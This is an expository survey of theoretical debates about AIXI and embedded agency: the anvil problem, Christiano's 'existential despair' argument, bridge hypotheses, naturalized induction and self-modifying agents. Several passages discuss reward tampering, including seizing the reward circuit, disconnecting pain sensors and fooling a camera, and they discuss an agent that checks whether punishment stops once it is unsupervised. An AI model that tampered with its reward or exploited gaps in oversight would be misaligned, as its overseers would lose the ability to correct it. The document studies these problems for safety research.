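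A parent who commented on *The Problem with AIXI* said that only constant supervision had kept the children from maiming or killing themselves by exactly this kind of mistake. Bensinger replied that the criticism of AIXI is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one. Elsewhere in the comments, Bensinger distinguished errors caused by too little data, which no learner can avoid, from errors caused by a bad prior. AIXI is supposed to be free of the second kind, but Bensinger argues that Solomonoff's prior causes them in any agent with a body.

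Xia suggests training AIXI to avoid destroying its hardware. A human with reward and punishment buttons would lower its reward a little as it starts to lift the anvil. The human would also expose it to small, reversible hardware changes, such as a magnet on a fuse that slows its right arm. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob raises three objections.

- AIXI would learn what its programmers consider deadly. If it expects them to overlook an unfamiliar danger, it expects no punishment and has no reason to stay away.
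- Small punishments do not outweigh the prospect of a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. A sufficient deterrent might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and the fear of it might then dominate everything AIXI does.
- AIXI would notice that punishment comes when a human hand approaches the button. Once alone, it could walk up to the cliff and confirm that nothing happens.

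Pain sensors would make up for the missing supervisor. If a blow to the robot's body automatically lowers the reward, the designer doesn't have to explain to AIXI what its body is, and AIXI can respond to the signal long before it understands it. Humans depend on pain in much the same way. Some people who cannot feel it have blinded themselves by poking their eyes, or have lost legs to sores they ignored. This casts doubt on Bensinger's suggestion that people avoid anvils mainly because they understand that their minds are physical. However, an agent that maximizes reward also gains by disconnecting its pain sensors.

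The specialist was fairly optimistic about training, at least at first. Adults keep children safe by warning, punishing and sometimes deceiving them, and AIXI, unlike a teenager, explores no more than its expected reward justifies. AIXI isn't guaranteed to perform well in every environment, but the specialist saw this as an advantage because more exploratory versions would be much harder to control. The specialist conceded that keeping AIXI safe this way over long periods might be very hard in practice. Rob allowed that the very best agents of this type might avoid destroying themselves.

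### Wyeth's off-policy version

Hutter always insisted to Wyeth that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, arguing that people have long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. As Wyeth summarized Hutter's view in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, an agent that watches itself write sees its own hand and pen, and so forms a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. Wyeth wondered whether AIXI could discover that this part is physical too, as humans can infer that thinking is physical by putting electrodes in a brain and seeing behavior change.

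The two disagreed for some time before they realized they were using different definitions of what AIXI does *off-policy*, that is, after a history with actions that AIXI would not have chosen. Tampering with the hardware produces such histories, but the best policy never does, so defining AIXI as the best policy does not settle how it acts after them.

The usual extension of the definition accepts the recorded actions and chooses the best next action from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's poor choices are not evidence about the rules of the game. Likewise, this version of AIXI learns nothing from the difference between its past actions and the ones it would have chosen, since none of its hypotheses describe where actions come from.

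Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions and reconstructs what AIXI would have done:

1. Compute the action that AIXI takes at the very start.
2. Combine it with the first percept that actually arrived, and compute the action AIXI would take next. Continue in this way up to the present.
3. Choose the best next action for this reconstructed history of computed actions and real percepts.

Suppose engineers attach an electrode that turns "left" into "right" whenever a current flows, and AIXI can see both its arm and the current.

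| Cycle | Current | Computed action | Actual action | Camera shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | left | left | left |
| 2 | off | left | left | left |
| 3 | on | left | right | right |
| 4 | on | left | right | right |

The usual version compares the actual actions with the camera images. They match in every cycle, so it keeps the hypothesis that the arm always obeys. Wyeth's version instead compares the computed actions with the images, which rules out that hypothesis in the third cycle. The remaining programs include one in which the arm obeys unless a current flows.

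More experiments of this kind would give weight to programs in which ordinary physics determines when the agent's actions go wrong. If a small current corrupts those actions briefly, crushing the processor will probably corrupt them permanently, possibly with zero reward forever. The agent then has a strong reason to leave the anvil alone. It still treats the processor as something that can come between its choices and their effects, and cannot believe that the processor computes those choices.

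For this version, Wyeth proved that every sequence of percepts has the same probability in two situations, so the expected reward is also the same. In the first, an agent of the new type acts in some environment while a fixed rule, possibly a random one, changes its actions on the way out. In the second, nobody tampers with AIXI, but the environment applies the same rule to the actions it receives. The results match because the new agent's choices depend only on its percepts, not on whether the changes happen inside the machine or outside.

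Wyeth interprets this as showing that the agent deals with corrupted actions optimally. The result depends on several assumptions. AIXI must break ties between equally good actions consistently. The rule that changes the actions must be computable, or the modified environment may not be in the hypothesis class. The tampering must affect only the actions, not the memory of percepts or the computation that reconstructs past choices, whereas a real anvil would damage both. For the agent to see which of its actions went wrong, its percepts must also contain an image of them, as in a mirror.

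"Optimally" here means as well as untouched AIXI would do in the modified environment, and AIXI has no general guarantee of doing well there. The theorem also does not cover anvils. The argument about them is informal, and it requires engineers to show the agent much of the outside world and tamper harmlessly with its hardware before giving it powerful limbs.

Wyeth listed further gaps. A real machine would run an approximation that improves with more computing power. It might classify its earlier, poorer choices as corrupted and conclude that more computing power prevents corruption. Wyeth could not prove whether this would happen. The agent also learns about its hardware only by observing interference, and seeing that computers exist might not be enough to make it suspect that it is part of the universe. Finally, it might decide that its choices never matter because physics already explains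 what its body does, a danger that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had raised in a separate argument. Wyeth expects the agent to avoid this conclusion, because predicting the physics of its processor would be much harder than computing its choices.

### No proof either way

Wyeth has said that nobody seems to have argued the anvil problem very rigorously, and that although we cannot assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, this does not prove that it would destroy itself. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors support this conclusion. Depending on the choice of universal machine, AIXI will either leave the anvil alone or drop it, provided it expects enough reward from doing so. A theorem that AIXI would or would not destroy itself would therefore have to restrict the choice of machine or include an assumption about what AIXI has already seen.

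## Christiano's argument that the agent would think its outputs do nothing

In the anvil problem, the agent fails to learn that a physical machine produces its choices. Christiano described the opposite failure in *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011). An agent like AIXI might learn physics so well that it could explain everything its machine does without referring to its own choices. It would then doubt that its outputs have any effect and start to behave erratically. Christiano considered self-destruction mild by comparison.

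### The box and its two wires

The agent is an approximation of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer in an indestructible box, so an anvil can't damage it. Wire W1 carries percepts in, and wire W2 carries actions out. Christiano assumed that the universe has a short description, including its starting state, and that the agent can infer it. Another 10,000 bits are enough to locate the two wires and specify when to read or set their voltages.

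Christiano first pretended that the agent could do perfect Solomonoff induction despite running on a physical computer. Two programs then fit its history:

- **Model 1** simulates the universe, including the computer in the box, but overrides physics in one place by setting W2 to whatever the agent outputs. The signals on W1 are the agent's percepts.
- **Model 2** simulates the same universe and takes the percepts from W1 in the same way, but it leaves W2 to physics and ignores the agent's outputs.

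Both models predict every percept correctly. The computer in the box produces the agent's outputs, so the simulated computer in Model 2 puts the right signals on W2 by itself. One reader objected that Model 2 is correct only if someone has cut the output wire, which the agent could easily test, but Model 2 has no cut wire. If the agent sends an unusual signal as a test, the simulated computer sends it too, and both models predict what happens next.

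The models differ only about outputs that the agent does not produce. Suppose it outputs 0. If it had output 1 instead, the wire would have carried 1 under Model 1 but still 0 under Model 2. This difference matters because AIXI chooses an action by comparing it with all the alternatives.

### Odds of 2^10,000 to 1

Model 2 is shorter because it contains no instructions for setting W2. Christiano put the difference at about 10,000 bits. If Model 2 is *L* bits long, the ratio of the two weights is

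$$\frac{2^{-L}}{2^{-(L+10{,}000)}} = 2^{10{,}000}$$

This number has 3,011 digits. Since both programs predict each percept with certainty, no observation changes the ratio.

The 10,000 bits are an assumption, which Christiano admitted he had "smuggled in by hypothesis". Another reader pointed out that Model 2 also has to locate W1, and asked how many more bits it would need to find W2 from there. Christiano agreed that the number would be substantially lower than the reader had suggested, but thought it was still large enough for the argument. Even a difference of 100 bits gives odds of about 10³⁰ to 1.

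### How a silly hypothesis could take control

Model 2 has nearly all the weight but no influence on the decision. Suppose that it predicts a total reward of 500, which it must then predict for every action. Model 1 has a tiny weight *w* and predicts 600 for one action and 400 for another. The expected rewards are

- first action: 500(1 − *w*) + 600*w*
- second action: 500(1 − *w*) + 400*w*

The first action is better by 200*w*, however small *w* is. With only these two models, the agent would act as if it were certain of Model 1.

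In the comments on *AIXI and Existential Despair*, a reader concluded that one might as well exclude all programs that ignore the agent's outputs. Wyeth later argued similarly that AIXI would disregard the possibility that the environment computes its actions, because it cancels out when AIXI compares actions. This objection is correct about Model 2, and Christiano had already raised it in the essay. It makes the odds of 2^10,000 to 1 irrelevant on their own, but it doesn't rule out programs that are almost as short as Model 2 and do respond to the agent's outputs.

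In Christiano's deliberately silly example, **Model 3** works like Model 2, except that the agent gets a large reward if it ever outputs the sequence 0011011000111010100. If this exception adds 100 bits, Model 3 is still 9,900 bits shorter than Model 1 and has 2^9,900 times its weight. Even a reward of 1 under Model 3 then outweighs any total reward possible under Model 1 in a realistic lifetime, so the agent outputs the sequence.

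No reward arrives, which eliminates Model 3. The agent then turns to Model 4, which predicts a reward for a different sequence. There are 524,288 sequences of this length alone, and even sequences thousands of digits long give programs shorter than Model 1, so the agent could never test them all.

Christiano did not expect an agent to do exactly this, because other programs would influence it in more complicated ways. He argued that its behavior would depend on arbitrary hypotheses instead of on what its actions really do. If it somehow accepted Model 1, it would have the anvil problem again, because it would not care about the machine that produces its outputs.

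### Could limited computing power save the agent?

Christiano considered whether a real machine's inability to do perfect induction might protect it. The environment contains the agent, so the agent cannot simulate all of it and can never fully check Model 2. Model 1 is easy to check whenever the agent can observe W2, because the agent only has to compare the signal with its own output.

Suppose the agent treats each signal it had no time to calculate under Model 2 as a coin flip. Each such signal halves Model 2's weight. After 10,000 of them, Model 2 has lost its advantage, and after another 100, Model 1 is ahead by about 10³⁰ to 1. The agent would then behave sensibly because it had failed to notice that physics explains its outputs.

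Christiano called it "very fragile" to rely on such a failure. An astronomer who has checked a theory of planetary orbits on hundreds of nights expects it to hold on other nights too. A good approximation of AIXI should likewise give some fixed probability to the hypothesis that Model 2 gets every signal right, rather than treat each unfinished calculation as a coin flip. If that probability is one in a thousand, the unchecked signals reduce Model 2's 10,000-bit advantage by only about 10 bits.

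The agent might also be able to watch its own hardware. If it sees even one of the events in the computer that cause the signal on W2, it can predict the signal from ordinary physics, and Model 1 adds very little. Finally, the agent's reasoning software might use the fact that an algorithm produces its outputs, if only to save computation. The agent would then give some probability to the two models being equivalent, and Christiano expected this to lead it to Model 2 eventually.

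### What free actions save

Wyeth's main objection is about program length. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) explains that AIXI does Solomonoff induction only on the percepts, so the actions are "free" and a program gains no weight by explaining them.

In the original discussion, a reader gave the example of an agent whose output wire leads to a repeater, which sends every signal straight back. "Return the last action" is a very short program, but a program that doesn't take the actions as input has to calculate all the agent's complicated outputs. Christiano answered that a simulation of the universe includes the agent anyway, so its outputs appear on W2 without any further assumption.

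A program that receives the agent's actions as input needs no bits to explain them, but it still needs bits to specify where in a simulated universe they go. Christiano's 10,000 bits are for specifying that location. In the original setup, Model 2 doesn't need extra bits to explain the actions either, because the short description of the universe already produces the box and everything in it. Wyeth's objection therefore doesn't refute the argument in that setup, unless some other program that uses the actions is shorter.

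A realistic agent would model only its surroundings, such as the room, so its programs would have to describe the objects there one by one. Model 2 has to include the computer's circuits and the contents of its memory. A version of Model 1 can omit these and use the agent's outputs instead. If describing the computer takes a million bits and describing the output wire takes 10,000, this version is 990,000 bits shorter than Model 2. Model 3 is longer still, since it is Model 2 with an exception added. A similar exception could be added to Model 1, but if it took 100 extra bits, the resulting model would have only about 10⁻³⁰ of Model 1's weight.

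Christiano expected similar problems in such realistic settings, "for identical reasons", but did not work out an example. Leaving out the agent's circuits makes Model 1 simpler only if the agent cannot see them. If it can, a model has to describe the circuits to predict what the agent sees.

### Do the strange hypotheses cancel?

Another reader argued that Model 3's effect would cancel out, because for every program that adds some reward after a certain sequence of outputs, another subtracts the same amount. If the two programs are equally long and the agent has never produced that sequence, they have equal weight and their effects cancel. Christiano had already considered this possibility and compared it to arguments about Pascal's Wager, in which a god who rewards worship is weighed against others who punish it. He thought it "outlandishly unlikely" that everything would cancel and leave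 normal behavior.

The cancellation has to be extremely precise. If the program that subtracts is one bit longer than its counterpart, it has half the weight, and half of the original effect remains. With the numbers above, the remaining half still has about 2^9,899 times the weight of Model 1. Limits on reward can also make the cancellation inexact. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent normally gets 0.9, a program can take away 0.9 but add only 0.1.

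AIXI's definition allows a universal machine on which such pairs are equally long, but does not require one. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, a single strange hypothesis controls AIXI's behavior by predicting that AIXI will lose all future reward if it deviates from a particular policy.

Such a threat is harder to eliminate than Model 3. The agent tests a promised reward by trying to get it, and one failure eliminates the hypothesis. But the agent avoids testing a threat, so that hypothesis survives. However, Leike and Hutter chose their machines to produce bad behavior. Neither Christiano nor the reader showed whether the strange hypotheses would cancel on an ordinary machine.

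### Can the agent contain a model of itself?

Model 2 also has to simulate the agent. When the agent runs Model 2 to predict its next percept, the simulated agent runs its own Model 2, which contains another simulated agent, and so on forever. One reader concluded that no computable approximation of AIXI would consider a world that contains a model of itself, so the problem would never arise.

Christiano agreed that the agent cannot simulate itself. In answer to a similar objection, he noted that people cannot simulate themselves either, but they still believe that human behavior follows from physical law and use that belief to make predictions. This is a good answer for an agent that can reason about programs without running them in full, but it does not help with AIXI, whose formula only adds up the outputs of programs. None of those programs can contain a working copy of AIXI, so an exact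 Model 2 of AIXI's own world is not among its hypotheses. Christiano's perfect reasoner on a physical computer is therefore a simplification that no actual agent could match.

When someone asked why Hutter and Legg had not noticed the problem, Christiano replied that AIXI works fine in the setting it was designed for. The argument concerns what happens when people build something like AIXI. It is most serious for a capable approximation that can observe its own hardware and reason abstractly about it. Wyeth accepts that the argument may apply where something can corrupt the agent's actions, and also to versions such as joint AIXI. Joint AIXI predicts its own actions, so it gives more weight to hypotheses that predict them well, as Wyeth and Hutter explain.

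### Training, or a better kind of hypothesis

Stuart Armstrong suggested in *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* (2014) that a human who controls the rewards might train an agent out of existential despair. Armstrong did not claim this would necessarily work, and thought it might require a human of "unfeasibly large intelligence". One commenter replied that training just changes the agent's prior, so its designers should choose a better prior directly.

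Training also does little to favor Christiano's Model 1 over Models 2 and 3. Model 2 simulates the trainer along with everything else, so it predicts each reward as well as Model 1 does, and the rewards cannot change the odds between them. The rewards don't count against Model 3 either, unless the agent happens to output the special sequence.

A reader of *AIXI and Existential Despair* proposed a different kind of program that, like Model 2, treats the agent's outputs as products of physics. But when the agent considers an output, the program predicts what the world would be like if the agent's own algorithm produced that output. The agent's choice then affects the prediction without any override at W2. An agent that believed this program could take account of its copies, since the same assumption would apply to them. The reader did not claim that AIXI would come to believe the program on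 its own, and Christiano doubted that even training could achieve this.

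## Naturalized induction: hypotheses about a world that contains the reasoner

By 2013 the objections to AIXI were scattered across mailing lists, blog comments, wiki pages and private emails. Late that year Bensinger began collecting them in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, partly to prepare newcomers for research workshops. The posts treated the objections as symptoms of one open problem, naturalized induction, which is the problem of how a reasoner should form hypotheses about a world that contains it and how probable it should consider each one. A formal statement of the problem followed in January 2015.

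### Bridge hypotheses

When blue light enters a robot's camera, register 7 in the robot's memory changes from 0 to 1, and the robot perceives blue. A theory of physics can describe the light, the camera and the register, but it does not include the robot's perception. To test the theory against its experience, the robot also needs a bridge hypothesis, which links physical states of the world to the reasoner's own experiences or computations. An example is "I perceive blue whenever register 7 holds a 1".

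The robot can be wrong about the bridge. For example, its perception may depend on register 8, which normally copies register 7, so a bridge to either register fits all its past experience. If a technician cuts the connection between the registers and sets only register 7 to 1, the robot sees no blue and learns that its perception depends on register 8. It can now predict that a magnet on register 8 might make it see blue in the dark. Yudkowsky gave the example of adding a new sensor, which turns some previously meaningless events in memory into observations. A reasoner with a fixed bridge cannot adjust to this change.

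Bensinger described two ways a reasoner can go wrong without bridges. A naive monist treats blueness as another property of outside objects. Bensinger compared this error to the workings of TALE-SPIN, an early story-writing program. A Cartesian treats its perceptions as belonging to a different world from its hardware. A naturalized reasoner would treat its perceptions as physical events and learn which events they are.

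Bridges need prior probabilities too. Suppose theory A takes 1,000 bits and needs a 50-bit bridge to fit the robot's percepts, while theory B takes 1,010 bits and needs a 30-bit bridge. If all bits count equally, the totals are 1,050 and 1,040, and B is about 1,000 times as probable as A. If bridge bits count only a quarter as much, A is 32 times as probable as B. Another post in the series, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward", partly because nobody knows the right penalty for each kind of complexity. A penalty scheme that suits one kind of brain might also fail when the brain's owner extends the visual cortex with new hardware.

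In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob argues that AIXI should have bridge hypotheses but instead has one rigid rule, that a percept is whatever the environment program prints. AIXI cannot consider whether its experience of a "4" is identical to certain bits inside the simulated world.

One commenter replied that AIXI's programs develop bridges by themselves. A program that simulates the world also needs an instruction for where to read off the percepts, for example from the electric fields at certain points in a memory chip. AIXI learns this instruction from experience with the rest of the program. Christiano's 10,000 bits for locating the two wires serve the same purpose. Yudkowsky accepted the commenter's account, except for the conclusion that AIXI would behave much like a human. AIXI can therefore learn a bridge for its percepts, but it has none for its choices, which its programs take as input.

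### Why Bensinger blamed Solomonoff induction

Bensinger argued that AIXI's faults would remain even with unlimited computing power. A Solomonoff inductor looks for the shortest program that could print its percepts, and so treats the world as a "qualia factory" that exists to supply it with experiences. Bensinger wanted a reasoner to look for the simplest lawful universe in which something like itself would happen to receive those percepts.

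The difference matters most for situations the reasoner has never been in. Someone who has never taken a hallucinogen can study its effects on other people and, assuming that all human brains work alike, predict its effects on their own brain. AIXI could predict the effects on other people equally well, but Rob sees no way for it to apply the result to itself.

A reader suggested putting several AIXI*tl* machines in a room with cameras and mirrors and letting each read the others' percepts through a cable. The shortest program that accounts for all this data might compute every machine's percepts by the same rule, including those of the machine doing the reasoning. If an anvil then hit one machine and its percepts turned to garbage, the others would expect an anvil to do the same to them. Another reader objected that the destruction of a twin is just one more input, and that, as in the copy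 game, an AIXI*tl* cannot represent its twin in full. But the shared rule only has to cover how percepts reach each machine, which may take far less computation than simulating how the machine reasons. The proposal therefore counts somewhat against Rob's claim, although nobody worked out the program lengths.

Bensinger named three symptoms of AIXI's Cartesianism: immortalism (which leads to the anvil problem), a lack of self-improvement, and preference solipsism. A preference solipsist's ultimate values all concern its own states. Suppose AIXI*tl* gets reward for doing useful laboratory work. By studying its hardware, it learns that the circuit that registers reward predicts its rewards as well as the work does. When the two differ, such as when current flows through the circuit but no work has been done, the circuit is the better predictor. AIXI*tl* then has reason to control the circuit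 directly.

Seizing its own reward, unlike destroying itself, is not a mistake by AIXI's own standards. Better self-knowledge makes the problem worse because it reveals more ways to tamper. Bensinger granted that an agent can seize its reward without being a Cartesian, and can be a Cartesian without seizing its reward, so naturalized induction alone would not fix preference solipsism.

In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, one reader proposed defining an agent's goals over its model of the world instead of its percepts. The agent could then find itself in the model, and only the hard problem of choosing the goals would remain. Alex Mennen had already designed a variant of AIXI along these lines. Others asked how to build such an agent, since it has direct access only to its perceptions and its designers would have to assign a value to every state of an arbitrary Turing machine. Bensinger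 expected Mennen's approach to help with reward tampering but worried that a Cartesian agent might still hold pictures of paperclips in front of its camera, believing that this fills the world with paperclips.

### Three repairs

Xia, the dialogue's defender of AIXI, first proposes to give AIXI*tl* a sense of its own memory. A scanner would report the state of each of its transistors as a 0 or a 1, so that AIXI*tl* could learn how its computations correspond to its hardware. Rob answers in *The Problem with AIXI* that the scanner would supply more data without changing how the agent plans. AIXI*tl* could predict the reports perfectly and still assume that its future actions will result from updating on its present memories.

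AIXI itself can misjudge actions that erase its memory. For example, a robot sees a door code, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and earns a reward of 1 if it enters the code correctly in the next cycle. The short route to the door passes a magnet that erases the code from the robot's memory. A detour avoids the magnet but reduces the reward by 0.1. Without the code the robot has to guess, so the expected reward is 0.5 for the short route and 0.9 for the detour. But AIXI's formula assumes that every later choice is the best one given the complete history, which includes the code. If the programs it uses as hypotheses don't alter its actions, AIXI values the short route at 1 and takes it.

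AIXI can avoid this error if, in some of its programs, passing the magnet scrambles the robot's later actions and so loses as much reward as forgetting does. If these programs have weight *w*, the short route is worth 1 − 0.5*w*, and AIXI takes the detour once *w* is above 0.2. It can thus learn to avoid magnets, though it represents them only as things that interfere with its actions. Learning this from accidents is difficult because, as Rob notes, a machine that forgets the tampering cannot learn from it.

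Xia next proposes giving AIXI more training data to try to give it an accurate model of its hardware. Rob has doubts about training by reward, and he also extends his argument about the DEATH symbol, arguing that for every program with a physical view of AIXI, a simpler one reproduces the same past and then makes unphysical predictions. More observations of the past would not separate them. Bensinger did not prove this claim about program length, and the statistician who had disputed it in the anvil case asked why Bensinger was so sure that the wrong view was the shorter one.

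Xia even considers misleading AIXI with a simulated hell. If AIXI spent its first cycles there, it might expect to return when its body breaks. Rob doubts that the effects of this false belief would stay contained. AIXI would discover the trick if it tested the belief, and if it were too afraid to do so, the same fear might spread to other decisions.

Finally, Xia points out that AIXI*tl* can contain models of itself, since a small program can encode generalizations about a much larger one, just as a brain can think about a galaxy. A sufficiently large AIXI*tl* even includes a program that reasons exactly as Rob does about AIXI*tl*. If naturalized reasoners really predict better, AIXI*tl* should learn to rely on that program. Rob replies that the program would first have to predict percepts better than all its rivals, and that this success would not show it to be reliable about changes to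 AIXI*tl*'s own reasoning. A machine that ran every possible program without comparing them with the evidence would also contain a copy of Rob, but it would not favor that copy's predictions.

This reply is weaker when hardware changes have visible effects, because programs that understand the hardware then predict percepts better, and stronger when the changes are unlike anything AIXI*tl* has observed. Xia also complains that Rob has no mathematics showing that simple universes combined with simple bridges would do any better, a worry Rob calls completely reasonable.

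### The induction problem in Soares's terms

The formal statement came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit that Yudkowsky had co-founded. Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) sets out what a theory of naturalized induction would have to specify. MIRI announced it in *New report* on January 22, 2015, as the fifth of six reports on its research agenda. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists realistic world-models as the first of four topics in the design of highly reliable agents.

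Soares began with Solomonoff's problem, in which an agent outside the environment predicts its output bit by bit. The possible environments are the set *T* of all Turing machines with an output tape that only moves forward. For a machine *M* (here not Solomonoff's prior), *M*ₜ is the bit it prints on turn *t*. The agent *A* sees the earlier bits and outputs *A*ₜ, its probability that the next bit is 1. Its score in this environment is

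$$S_M(A)=\sum_{t=1}^{\lceil M\rceil}\Big[M_t\log A_t+(1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\Big]$$

where ⌈*M*⌉ is the last turn on which *M* prints anything, possibly infinity. Only one of the two terms counts on each turn. With natural logarithms, an agent that gives a 1 a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 if the 1 appears and −2.30 if it does not. Higher scores are better, and a perfect predictor scores 0. The overall score weights each machine by its length ⟨*M*⟩, as Solomonoff's prior does:

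$$SI(A)=\sum_{M\in T}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A)$$

Solomonoff induction is the ideal solution to this problem. A naturalized version would need its own set of environments, score and weights, and Soares found it unclear what each of these should be.

- **Environments.** Most Turing machines do not contain the agent, so it makes little sense to test the agent on them. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a machine to embed an algorithm. The set must also contain the real world, whose physics may turn out to be as surprising to us as quantum mechanics would have been to Newton's followers.
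- **Score.** An embedded agent can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict, and it is unclear whether it should get credit for this. The environment can also alter the agent's internals, and the boundary between the two can move.
- **Weights.** Simple worlds should count for more, but a measure of simplicity for "possible realities" may be hard to define.

Solomonoff induction also works by being larger than its environment, since it considers every Turing machine and one of them is the real environment. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, and limiting the size of its hypotheses does not solve this problem. Like AIXI*tl*, a limited inductor runs for longer than any program it considers. The world that computes it must run at least as long, so its hypotheses cannot include that world. Soares concluded that the inductor would assign zero probability to its own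 existence.

The inductor assigns zero probability to the exact machine that computes its world, but its hypotheses may still include a faster program that prints the same observations. It is no longer guaranteed to learn, however, because that guarantee covers only environments in its hypothesis class. Soares thought a solution would require reasoning about environments too large to compute, for which no satisfactory theory existed in 2015.

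Vanessa Kosoy later approached the problem with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that allows incomplete hypotheses. Episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022) gives an example with one bit per day. A hypothesis may describe the bits on even days and leave the odd days open. The theory represents such a hypothesis by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A reasoner can then hold definite beliefs about some features of a world it could never fully simulate. In the physicalist version, hypotheses also cover which computations the world runs, which replaces separate bridge rules.

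### Finding the goal inside the model

An agent also has to act. For agents outside their environment, Soares used Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, which in the same notation is

$$LH(A)=\sum_{M\in T_r}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,R_M(A)$$

Here *R*_M(*A*) is the agent's total reward in environment *M*, and *T*ᵣ is the set of environments in which this total always lies between 0 and 1. AIXI shows how to get a high score, so if real agents faced this problem, building intelligent machines would only require approximating AIXI.

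The measure rewards agents for what they observe, while people usually care about what happens. An agent that earns reward whenever its camera shows smiling faces can put a photograph in front of the lens. Designers cannot foresee every such shortcut. Soares cited an automated search that was supposed to design an oscillating circuit but instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers.

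To avoid disputes about human values, Soares chose a goal that seems easy to define: make as much diamond as possible. The score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. The theory provides a Turing machine and a history of observations and actions, so computing the score requires finding the atoms in the machine's internal representation. This is the problem of ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of basic things a model uses to describe the world.

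Suppose the agent's first good model stores a list of atoms and their positions. A short routine can count the right bonds in that list. Later the agent finds a better model, based on quantum mechanics, with no such list. The routine now returns zero or nonsense, although the diamonds have not changed. Something in the new model must correspond to atoms, but the correspondence may be convoluted and full of borderline cases. Dai raised the same difficulty in 2002. Moving an agent's goals from its percepts to its world model, as Bensinger's reader proposed, does not solve this problem, which would arise even for an agent outside its world.

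### Must a reasoner be among its own hypotheses?

The anonymous AIXI specialist who had answered Bensinger's anvil argument denied that AIXI needs to be in its own hypothesis class, at least for questions about damage and death. The specialist suspected that no agent, human or otherwise, can fully understand itself, but had no proof. An agent can still learn how its percepts depend on earlier percepts and actions, the specialist argued, and AIXI does learn this. A second specialist called the dialogue good philosophy but thought it might matter only for an AIXI far more intelligent than humans. For building AI up to the human level, this specialist considered the issue as irrelevant as the hard problem of consciousness.

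The statistician also argued, in the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, that if naturalized induction is a computer program, it is in AIXI's hypothesis space "by definition". This limits how much better a naturalized reasoner could be at prediction. If its program is 1,000 bits long, Solomonoff induction needs at most about 1,000 bits of evidence to catch up. But the limit applies only to predictions of what the agent actually observes, and the agent could make a fatal mistake before it has enough evidence.

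Bensinger replied that AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis but not every indexical hypothesis, that is, every hypothesis about where it is in the world. One of AIXI's programs may simulate a scientist who knows everything about AIXI, but none represents AIXI as "me". Bensinger added that AIXI would probably give its naturalistic programs too little weight. Dai thought that updateless decision theory might make special bridge hypotheses unnecessary, but Yudkowsky accepted this as at most a partial answer.

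Another commenter described programs that come close to an indexical hypothesis. Each program takes AIXI's next action as input, ignores all later ones and hands control to a simulated agent, which must be a computable approximation of AIXI. If the next action drops an anvil on the simulated agent, future reward falls, so AIXI has a reason to avoid that action. Each program is useful for only one decision, but specifying the cycle in which the simulated agent takes over requires only about 20 bits even after a million cycles. The commenter left open how AIXI would come to give these programs enough weight, and suggested that it might need innate knowledge and teaching, as humans do.

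Soares describes a game that is harder for AIXI's defenders to answer. An agent faces a box of prizes. It can take a single prize for a reward of 1, or it can perform an action, X, that cracks the box open for a reward of 10. Finding out how to do X requires a very long calculation, and the box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. The reward therefore depends on how much the agent computes as well as what it does. Two programs that always choose the same actions can get different rewards because one finds X with less computation. Legg and Hutter's measure must give both the same score, since it defines an agent as a rule that turns observations into actions.

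The specialist's description of what an agent has to learn also omits the heat produced by the agent's own computation. AIXI might notice that boxes like this one tend to explode while it is working on a difficult problem. But the amount of computation is not one of its actions, so it cannot choose to think less.

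## Self-modification: agents whose code can be read or rewritten

AIXI also cannot choose to change how it makes decisions, because its formula assumes that it will always choose by the same rule. This doesn't matter for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which has no use for better software. But a real machine might want to replace a slow routine, spread itself over many computers or hand its work to a program it has written. It would then have to predict how the changed version would choose, which AIXI's formula fixes in advance.

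### An agent that the environment computes

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring removed the boundary between agent and environment in two steps. First, they moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can read and overwrite them. In each cycle, the agent proposes its next program and the environment determines which program it gets, but a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs that program. Second, they dropped this machine and let the environment compute the agent, as it computes everything else, so the agent gets only as much time and memory as the environment provides.

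Their definition of the best agent considers every initial program up to a fixed length, the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. Once a program starts running in the environment, a probability distribution, ρ, describes how the agent's state is likely to develop. A utility function gives every history of states a value between 0 and 1, and later values count for less so that the total stays finite. The best agent is the initial program with the highest expected total. The definition contains no actions or percepts, and the length limit applies only to the initial program.

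Orseau and Ring's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbors. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. A starting square that loses its heart with probability 10% per step keeps it for 9 steps on average, while one that loses it with probability 1% keeps it for 99, so the second square ranks higher under the definition. The ranking doesn't depend on whether a square dodges gliders cleverly or just has a thick wall, and nothing inside the square has to represent the goal.

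When an embedded agent calculates the effects of its actions, the calculation itself changes the world, so the calculation would have to include itself. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by comparing programs only by their results. The best program will handle self-reference as far as doing so improves its results. The programmers still have to find that program, and Orseau and Ring admitted that we know far too little about the universe we live in, which they denote by ρ. No single learner can be best in every environment, because an environment that can read a learner's code can punish that learner specifically.

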